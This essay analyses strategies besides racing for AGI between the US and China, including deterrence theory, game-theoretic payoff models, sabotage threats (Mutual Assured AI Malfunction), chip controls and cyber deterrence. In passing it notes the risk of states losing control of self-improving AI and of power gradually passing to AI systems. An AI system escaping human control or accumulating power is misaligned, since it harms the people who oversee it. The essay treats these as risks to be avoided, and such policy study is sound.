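# Deterring Rivals and Restricting Their Access to AI as Alternatives to an AGI Race

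## The AGI race and the basic ideas of deterrence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The largest American AI companies are trying to build it, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. Many people in Washington believe that the country that builds AGI first could dominate the other, and they usually conclude that the United States should race. A government can share much of that belief and still think a race too dangerous, because developers in a hurry tend to give up some safety and a rival that expects to lose may attack before it loses. Most proposals for dealing with a rival's AI without racing borrow from the theory of deterrence, which strategists developed for nuclear weapons, or from the older practice of keeping sensitive technology from opponents.

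### What a race would be for

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as human-level performance on "a wide variety of tasks". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires more. Its definition covers systems that act on their own over long periods and equal the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is more capable than either definition requires, and means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

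How AGI is defined affects policy. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the US government on a rival's AGI project. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought AGI would favour whoever moved first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

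The first mover in an AGI race hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and everyone else fears that it will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which refers to "complete world domination". The argument is that if AI systems can do most work, including research, large numbers of them could speed up a country's economy and technology so much that it gains military superiority. CNAS doubts that this would happen automatically. A state with AGI would still have to find valuable uses for it that beat the cheaper alternatives, and in some fields it might find none. Nobody can test either view yet, but a government that believes AGI would bring a decisive advantage will act on that belief anyway.

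What a rival can do to an AI project depends partly on two of its ingredients, compute and model weights. Compute is the processing power, mainly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. It is bulky and very expensive. Brookings' 2026 commentary *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced $650 billion of AI spending for that year alone. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are only files, and anyone who has them can run the model without the company that trained it. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, while developers of "closed" models keep them on their own servers and sell access.

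The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races if its decisions about advanced AI are driven mainly by the aim of reaching AGI before anyone else. They find four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will. They then model the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and each gets 2 instead of 3. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later reject this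 ranking.

Even so, the table helps show what a threat could do. Suppose each country can credibly threaten to wreck the project of a lone racer, so that racing alone brings 1 instead of 4. A country that expects its rival to hold back now does better to hold back too, but one that expects its rival to race still races, because 2 beats 0. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what each side believes about the other's plans.

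### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means stopping them from doing something by making them expect to be worse off if they do it. Deterrence requires an act that the deterring state wants to prevent, a red line, and a threat to back it up. A red line is an act that a state says, or lets others infer, will trigger a response. The adversary must also notice the threat, believe it, and weigh what it could lose against what it could gain.

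Some arithmetic shows how the parts fit together. Say that the adversary values the prize at *G*, gives itself a chance *s* of getting it, and must spend *C* on the attempt. It also thinks that crossing the line adds a probability *q* of suffering some harm *H*. It goes ahead if

*s* × *G* − *C* > *q* × *H*

Every quantity here is the adversary's estimate, so a threat it does not believe adds nothing to the right-hand side. Harm it expects to suffer anyway also adds nothing, because a state that expects sabotage whether or not it crosses the line has no reason to stay behind it.

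Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed, which lowers *s*. A heavy bicycle lock deters thieves this way, and mines and anti-ship missiles along a coast deter an invasion fleet. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm that outweighs its gains, which raises *q* or *H*. A shop that prosecutes every shoplifter relies on punishment, as does a nuclear power that could not hold its border against an invasion but threatens to destroy the invader's cities.

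In an invented example, an adversary has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the attempt costs 20. The attempt is therefore worth 60 to the adversary. Defences that cut the chance of success to 10% would turn that gain into an expected loss of 10. A threatened harm of 200 would also deter the adversary if it put the chance of suffering that harm above 30%. If the prize is instead a decisive strategic advantage worth 1,000, the attempt is worth 780, and the same threat fails even if the adversary is certain that it will suffer the harm. Defences would have to push the chance of success below 2% to deter it. Whatever the exact figures, the more firmly a government believes that AGI brings dominance, the harder it is to deter from building it. Rivals that share this belief will accept large sacrifices to stop that government.

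Deterrence aims to keep things as they are, while compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, aims to force a state to stop what it is already doing. A guard dog sign deters burglars without the owner having to do anything more. NATO's promise to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all is meant to deter invaders in the same way. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant unless the drumming stops is using compellence. NATO used it in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days until Belgrade agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo. Compellence is usually harder because a state that gives in has to back down publicly, whereas a state that obeys a deterrent threat can say it never meant to act.

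Demanding that a rival stop training advanced AI models is compellence, because its laboratories are already training them, while demanding that it never take some later step, such as handing the design of new AI systems over to AI entirely, is deterrence. A government could obey the second demand with less loss of face.

Mutual assured destruction is the best-known case of deterrence by punishment. Each of two nuclear powers keeps enough weapons, on submarines and elsewhere, to survive a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker, so neither gains by striking first. This depends on the retaliation getting through. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because a country with good enough defences might strike first and hope to survive the retaliation. Each side must also know who attacked it. Some strategists now propose a standoff with a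 deliberately similar name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. But losing a data centre is far less serious than losing a country, and an AI project is harder to watch than a missile field, so the nuclear record does not show that the newer idea would work.

### How far China trails

The strongest public models at the end of 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Most estimates of this gap compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is a fair stand-in for comparing the two countries because, as Brookings notes, most of China's leading models are open and most of America's are closed.

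In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. The overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

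The 93-day lag includes the time that has passed since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, when the lag was 64 days. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded at the time that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so the lag to first public use was about 52 days. Willison also reports a different Artificial Analysis score on which Kimi, at 55, ranked above three of the leading American models, all at 53, and below only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. But Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. Public scores do not cover those models, which would matter most to a foreign government worried about a secret project.

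Other testers find wider gaps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three in October 2025.

Hacking is the AI skill most relevant to sabotage and theft, and China lags further behind in it than on Raschka's general measure. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, using slightly older models, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a similar gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the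 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Estimates of China's lag range from under two months to about eight because they use different models, tests and dates, so averaging them would be a mistake. None puts China years behind. Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on how quickly AI speeds up its own development near AGI, which is one of the points the two camps dispute.

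### Whether Beijing is racing

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Thompson (2026) says he often hears the American argument that the United States should slow down for safety's sake but cannot unless China does, and China won't. The evidence for the last claim, which is about Chinese intentions, is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and the independent researcher Kristy Loke found in a 2025 article for The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They reported that most of Beijing's influential advisers did not think AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably inadequate for it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Policy aimed instead to get useful AI into ordinary firms, as part of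 a move away from growth through cheap exports. In their view, the real race was between American companies that used the prospect of Chinese AGI to argue for energy, data and lighter regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* documents that lobbying in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings, but it is not independent support because it draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote.

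Reporting from 2026 agrees that China prioritizes AI adoption. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings finds that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption, and AI in cars, phones and robots, and that AGI is a less common topic there than in America. It names two major exceptions: Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba.

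Brookings also gives a reason for caution about all such evidence. Chinese companies economise on chips partly because American export controls (restrictions on rivals' access to AI chips) and smaller budgets leave them little choice. From outside, a country that lacks the chips or money to race would look much like one that does not want to, but only the former would speed up if chips became plentiful.

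The picture of China's AGI ambitions has also shifted since 2025. CNAS weighed four competing interpretations of China's approach and concluded in August 2026 that the truth was a "messy and still-developing mix" of them all. AGI was rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but it was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley and might never become so. By November, Chinese laboratory leaders were talking openly about AI that improves itself, according to the blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, wants its next one to be "fully self-training". That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for a slowdown. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

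The 2025 finding still looks right about the Chinese state, which has announced no crash programme, but less reliable about the country's companies. A threat meant to stop China from racing to AGI may be aimed at something Beijing has not decided to do, and could help persuade it to do so.

### Threats, protection and restriction

A state that wants to avoid racing has three quite different tools, and arguments about them often go wrong by treating them as one.

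A state can warn a rival that it will disable any attempt at AI dominance. This threat combines denial with punishment, because the attempt would fail and the rival would lose expensive equipment. CNAS moves partway toward this approach by advising Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

A country can use deterrence to protect its own AGI project from sabotage of its data centres or theft of its weights. The threat covers only attacks, so rivals remain free to build whatever they like. Both the United States and China have reason to want this protection. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and Chinese planners can read that recommendation too.

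A state can also restrict a rival's access to chips, models and know-how. Restriction can work without a threat, and regardless of what the rival believes about anyone's resolve, because a laboratory cannot train models on chips it cannot get. But the rival cannot avoid the loss by behaving well unless the restricting state offers to lift the controls in return.

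## Why states might deter or restrict rivals instead of racing

Threats, protection and restriction are worth their drawbacks only if racing is a bad idea, and many influential people favor racing.

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name several advocates of racing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries building AGI before authoritarian ones do. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays reportedly found readers in Washington, wrote that "the free world's very survival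 will be at stake". Amodei may no longer belong on this list, since the title of his September 2026 essay, *We must pace the frontier*, cited in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), suggests that he doesn't favour racing at full speed.

The case for racing fails if AGI is far off, if it brings no decisive strategic advantage, if it does not matter who wins, or if nobody else will race. To show that the winner matters, supporters of racing usually point to what an authoritarian government could do with that much power, such as ending free elections at home and abroad.

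Supporters of racing also have answers to worries about safety. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay would postpone these benefits. Safety research may also depend on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as assistants. If so, slowing AI down would also slow safety research. And if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could become a huge one.

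The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. She thinks the most dangerous time is the murky period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race would shorten that period. But her argument depends on the race being fairly open as well as fast, and she admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive could lose out. She also put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If AGI is closer than that, the murky period will be short anyway and states will gain less by hurrying.

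### Revising the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma used to argue for racing and revise its payoffs three times. The table shows one country's payoffs in each version. The other country faces the same payoffs because the game is symmetrical.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
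| Counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They first cut the payoff for a two-sided race from 2 to 1, because they think racers underestimate the danger. Aligning AI, which means making it do what its developers intend, would not be enough to keep the winner safe, though racers tend to assume it would. The people in charge of an aligned AGI could still misuse it, and a frightened rival could still start a preventive war (attacking now because it expects its opponent to be stronger later). Societies could also gradually hand power to AI systems because their competitors do. The remedies are largely political, and treaties are harder to speed up than software development.

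A race would also weaken safety research. Much of that research tests whether a model is too dangerous to release, and the results are of little use to a developer that would lose the race by stopping. If development runs twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies allowing them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

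These are good reasons to dislike a race, but in the table a state still does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0).

The next revision lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progressing through numbered levels. A country with level 30 AI might dominate one with level 15, even if a country with level 16 could not. The winner would therefore need a big lead, and big leads are hard to keep. A rival can steal the model weights, train its own model on the leader's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Military strength would also still depend on manufacturing large numbers of weapons. Self-improving AI could open up a big lead, but it would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case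 no country would have the advantage. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) likewise allows that some early leads may fade while others reinforce themselves.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense, which requires a higher payoff whatever the rival does. Racing is still weakly dominant, because it now has the same payoff as holding back if the rival holds back (3 either way) and a higher payoff if the rival races (1 against 0). A government that saw even a 1% chance of its rival racing would do better to race.

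This version is also odd because the payoff for the country that holds back alone stays at 0, even though its rival may not gain domination by winning. If that payoff rose to 2, holding back would be the weakly dominant choice instead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside a related point: human extinction might be worse than a rival's victory, and a country that believed this would have less reason to join a race that had already begun.

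Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last revision of the game raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence could reduce the dangers. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Holding back is now better if the rival holds back (5 against 3), but racing is still better if the rival races. If the payoffs measured how much better each outcome is, instead of only ranking them, a country should hold back whenever it thought the chance of its rival holding back was above one in three. The rise to 5 owes more to cooperation than to deterrence, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum end up unsure whether states should use deterrence at all.

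### When the danger is enough

Hand-picked payoffs can support almost any conclusion, so it helps to have a model that shows where they come from. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let two countries choose between a careful pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If only one country accelerates, the careful one has a chance *x* of finishing first, which is below a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the added risk of catastrophe. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

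(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left-hand side is what a country expects to gain by racing while its rival does not. Suppose that the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a racing one. Racing against a careful rival then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 80, or 16. If the shared expected loss from catastrophe is 10, both countries race. If it is 25, they are in a stag hunt, and neither gains by racing as long as the other is careful. But each still races if it expects the other to, because holding back would not remove the risk of catastrophe and racing would improve its chance of winning. A country therefore does better to hold back only if it is more than 64% sure that its rival will.

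Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds. In each round AGI may or may not arrive, and until it does both countries gain something from ordinary AI. Mutual caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful progress brings large benefits. As AGI gets closer, the prize counts for more, which is a reason to settle any threats or agreements early. In the model, the countries are identical and agree about the risks, but Washington and Beijing may disagree about them.

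*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result. In its model of an AGI race, the size of the potential catastrophe has no effect on whether a country waits or presses ahead. In a nuclear standoff, the paper notes, waiting keeps everyone alive, and the worse the retaliation would be, the bigger the prize must be to justify striking first. The AGI model has no retaliation. The loser is left with almost nothing, and waiting does not make a catastrophe any less likely because the other country will press ahead. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as already stuck in this "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing.

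The bleak result depends on the assumption that one country's choice cannot influence the other's. If waiting, bargaining or threatening could persuade the rival to wait, the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

### Changing what the rival does

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no rival is certain to race whatever other countries do, and they do not say whether a country should race against such a rival. A country that starts racing signals to its opponents that they need to race too, so the belief that a race is inevitable can cause one. In 2025, they argued that no real AGI race had begun, because governments were spending relatively little on frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing the weights of many leading models.

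A country can also try to change its rival's mind by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters attack in a nuclear standoff. Being able to do so would lower the expected payoff from racing alone and raise that from holding back alone, because the country that held back could stop the racer without having to catch up. Suppose that, in the version where the decisive advantage is in doubt, racing alone now brings 1 and holding back alone brings 2. Holding back is then better whether the rival also holds back (3 against 1) or races (2 against 1).

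Deterrence by sabotage assumes that the sabotage would work, that both sides know it, and that nobody starts a war over it. It also assumes that states would threaten sabotage without carrying it out, which is a better outcome than the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) predicts. In that model, a single-round game between the United States and China, both countries choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the game less stable, while adding catastrophic risks that both countries share could make cooperation possible.

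### The alternatives compared

Sabotage threats are one of at least five alternatives to racing. These alternatives require different government actions and rest on different objections to the case for racing.

| Alternative | What the state does | Its own AI development | What it disputes in the case for racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual sabotage threats | Prepares to disable any bid for dominance and expects rivals to do the same | Stops short of a bid for dominance | The rival will race whatever happens |
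| Denial of inputs | Keeps chips, models and know-how from the rival | Usually continues at full speed | The rival will be able to race |
| AGI Rideout | Makes its AI industry hard to knock out and prepares to counter new weapons | Continues, with no set pace | The first to AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage |
| Restraint in foreign policy | Cuts military commitments and eases punitive trade measures | Continues, with more investment and lighter regulation | The country's security depends on staying ahead |
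| Negotiated limits | Accepts shared rules and checks on its own laboratories | Slows down or follows the rules | The rival will race whatever happens |

Supporters of threats, denial and negotiated limits can agree with racers that losing to a rival would be a disaster, but they want to stop the rival from racing. Rideout and restraint are meant to make coming second less disastrous, which amounts to raising the 0 for coming second in the payoff tables.

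The best-known plan for deterring rivals with threats of sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of AI. Under the plan, a government would have to accept that rivals can wreck its most valuable industry if it goes too far. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND called such threats "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself count as an act of war, and that resisting one is self-defence. Even if the threats are justified, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they could work permanently, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers reach today's frontier without large data centres, which are the easiest targets. They think deterrence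 could give states time, and that the value of that time depends on how states use it.

Denying rivals inputs requires much less of a government at home. Its companies lose some sales, but nobody has to slow down or let in inspectors. Denial is also compatible with everything that supporters of racing believe, which is probably one reason it has been easier to win support for in Washington than the other four.

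The RAND researchers David Frelinger and Karl Mueller proposed Rideout in April 2026, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, a country rides out an attack if it can absorb the blow and still retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for AGI in a similar spirit, by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter any new military capabilities a rival gets from AI. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as possible, and they say it is not a plan for winning the race or slowing AI down.

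Mueller had already set out much of the defensive side in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A country can shoot down incoming missiles, hide its facilities, harden them, or spread them out (including among allies) so that no single loss is crippling. Unlike a threat of retaliation, these measures don't have to be believed to work. But the country has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can target whichever weak point is left. They may also slow down the AI work they protect, which matters most to a government whose priority is being first.

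In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes Resilient Equilibrium, which is similar to Rideout. It adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, along with enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr thinks superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so there will be no single moment when one country can seize control. Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that a country's long-run benefit from AI is its gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so managing those risks well is a competitive advantage.

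These alternatives to racing work better if AI does not suddenly open an enormous gap between rivals. Hardened data centres would do little to reassure a country whose rival had gone from slightly ahead to decades ahead in a year. The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even then a country with well-protected nuclear weapons would be extremely hard to conquer or coerce. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of those weapons at once, using a plan it could never properly test, while the defender used decoys and moved its forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less confident, because AI might get much better at finding missiles and submarines. Fearon's argument seems stronger about what AGI could do than about what governments will fear, and Mueller warns that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could start a war.

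The case for restraint also relies on nuclear deterrence. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, make this case in CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*. They argue that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat to the United States, and that a gap between the two countries matters only if it is large enough to endanger the American homeland. They would therefore cut back overseas military commitments and put the effort into data, chips, energy and supply chains. They also favour less punitive trade policies, because the United States also depends on foreign suppliers. China controls 98% of the world's gallium supply and processes 90% of its rare earths, and it briefly restricted exports of critical minerals during a recent trade dispute.

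Lonergan and Jensen use "restraint" in its foreign policy sense. They still want the United States to lead in AI, and they recommend lighter regulation so that American companies can grow. They do not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. Their plan might calm relations with China, but it would do little about accidents or loss of control, which are a large part of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing.

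Negotiated limits address those dangers most directly, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer them. States could agree on safety tests, or agree not to build AGI until they know how to do it safely, and penalise anyone who cheats. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to some extent during the Cold War. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that either race towards superintelligence or pause, and works out how bad a race must be for them before pausing is in their own interest. Self-interest could be enough to make both states pause, but only if each can tell whether the other has paused.

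Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can manage this. Civilian and military AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to examine both economic and military secrets. They suggest a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. This proposal is more modest than a pause and would leave the race for AGI mostly unaffected.

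### Racing by other means

Some of these alternatives look a lot like racing. If the United States cuts off China's supply of chips while its own companies build as fast as they can, it is still trying to finish first, partly by slowing its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own account of racing supports this objection. They say a racer prioritizes avoiding anything that might slow its own AI development and trying to slow down its competitors.

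They nevertheless do not count mutual sabotage threats as racing. They concede that slowing a rival is one of the main aims of a race, but argue that when both sides can sabotage each other, both slow down. This is reasonable as long as the threat works both ways. If one country could protect its data centres and still hit its rival's, only the rival would slow down, and the arrangement would turn back into a race.

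Chip controls do not work both ways in this sense, so the exemption does not cover them. Whether they count as racing depends on their purpose, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing by what mainly drives a country's decisions. A government could restrict a rival to gain time and use that time for safety, and it would not be racing. But it could also use the same controls to extend its lead while removing rules at home. Officials can claim the first purpose while pursuing the second, so the rival can judge only by their actions.

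The plan for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has the same problem. Mazarr describes its threats as part of a package that also includes restricting the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI. A rival might accept the threats as a mutual limit and still see the rest of the package as an attempt to win.

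## How cyber deterrence between states works

A country that chooses any alternative to racing still needs to guard its AI at home, because a rival could steal its models or wreck its data centres. Much of that danger would come from cyberattacks, which are harder to deter than nuclear attacks.

Cyber deterrence usually means discouraging hostile acts in computer networks by threatening a response, such as sanctions, missiles or hacking. The term can also mean threatening a cyberattack to discourage something else, as when a state threatens to hack a rival's AI project. A country that wants to protect its own AI needs the first kind.

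Specialists divide hostile acts in computer networks into exploitation, which copies information, and attack, which disrupts or destroys. The political scientist Joseph Nye (2017) notes in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* that exploitation is far more common, and that it can be hard to tell whether someone planted a piece of code for spying or sabotage.

### From intrusion to response

In *Cyberdeterrence and Cyberwar* (2009), Martin Libicki of RAND listed nine questions for a state considering retaliation against a cyberattack. Cold War nuclear planners hardly had to ask most of them. Libicki considers three most important: whether the state knows who attacked it, whether it can put something the attacker values at risk, and whether it can do so repeatedly.

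The victim must first notice the attack. A country hit by a nuclear weapon knows it immediately, but a company may never find out that a spy has copied its files, because the originals are still there. Libicki points out that even after a theft is over, the victim usually has little idea what the thief took. Victims can also mistake failures for attacks, since computers fail for many innocent reasons. Untended trees in Ohio, for example, started the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States.

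The next step is attribution, establishing who carried out an attack. Radar can track a missile back to its launch site, but cyberattacks are harder to trace because hackers can route them through other people's computers in several countries. Even finding the right computer does not reveal who was using it or who gave the order. The culprit could be a government unit, an official acting without permission, a criminal gang or a group of patriotic amateurs. When hijacked computers swamped Estonian websites in 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a war memorial, some of the traffic led back to the Kremlin. Two years later, Libicki still saw no solid evidence that the Russian state was involved.

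Doubt about attribution weakens a threat. Suppose an operation would bring the attacker a net gain of 10. If the attacker sees a 50% chance that the victim will identify and punish it, the punishment has to exceed 20 to deter it. If it sees a 5% chance, the punishment has to exceed 200, which is twenty times the attacker's gain and which other countries would probably think excessive. Heavy punishments can also make attribution harder, because they give third parties a stronger motive to frame someone else and encourage attackers to hide better.

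Nye describes three audiences for proof of who carried out a cyberattack, and each needs a different amount. The victim's government wants to be fairly sure before it risks a conflict, but it can use secret sources. The attacker knows what it did, but not how much the victim has found out. The public at home and abroad may want to see evidence, but releasing it can expose intelligence sources. After North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the American government's accusation. The doubts faded when the press reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks, but the report also exposed a valuable source.

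In 2009, Libicki saw no reason to expect attribution of cyberattacks to improve. In 2017, Nye was more hopeful, partly because private companies had begun investigating attacks and could publish evidence without exposing government spies. Nye's view seems to have held up better. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the US government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, often to a specific group, though it still struggles to prove its case in public.

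After a government names a culprit, it has to choose a response. Libicki ranks the options from mild to severe as diplomatic, economic, cyber, military and nuclear. During the Cold War, both sides recognised that any use of nuclear weapons would cross a threshold. Cyberattacks range from trivial to disastrous, so a state that does not want to retaliate for all of them has to set a threshold and then show that an attack crossed it. Under the laws of war as Nye describes them, a cyber operation counts as an armed attack only if it destroys property or injures or kills people, so stealing an AI model would not count, however valuable the model is.

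Answering a cyberattack with another cyberattack may achieve little, since some attackers have few networks worth hitting. A country that is behind in AI might even welcome an exchange of attacks on both sides' AI industries. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to a chess player trading a rook for a queen. The victim can retaliate more harshly, but Libicki warns that a fight that starts in computer networks can spread to the physical world. Cold War planners did not worry that nuclear retaliation would escalate in this way, because there was no higher level of war.

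### Why cyber threats are hard to make believable

Cyber threats are harder to make credible than nuclear threats because revealing a cyber weapon can make it useless. The United States and the Soviet Union could show that their nuclear threats were real by testing weapons and parading missiles, without making the weapons less dangerous. A cyber weapon usually exploits a particular flaw in a particular system, and once the system's owner learns of the flaw, it can repair the software or unplug the machine. If the United States announced that it could shut down China's Three Gorges Dam by hacking, Chinese engineers would know which computers to check, but if it said nothing, China would have no specific reason to fear an attack.

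Using a cyber weapon also reveals the flaw it exploits, which the target can then fix. A second cyberattack may therefore need a new flaw, whereas the thousandth nuclear bomb, as Libicki puts it, could be as powerful as the first. A state that has suffered retaliation once may even conclude that its repairs will make it safer next time.

Retaliation also needs preparation long in advance. A missile crew can target a city without ever having been there, but hackers usually have to break into a network in peacetime, learn how it works and leave hidden code so that they can return. They then have to maintain that access as the owner changes the software. Even with good preparation, they can't be sure what an attack will do. Libicki notes that the same attack can produce very different results when engineers repeat it on a test copy of the system.

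Code that a foreign state plants in a network for retaliation looks much like code for spying or a first strike, so the network's owner cannot easily tell what it is for. Nye cites reports that Russia and China had put malware into the American power grid, and asks whether they meant it to be found and taken as a warning. Even if they did, a state preparing to attack would have done much the same thing. Covert access to a rival's AI data centre would be just as ambiguous, and a government that feared losing the race to AGI would probably assume it was preparation for an attack.

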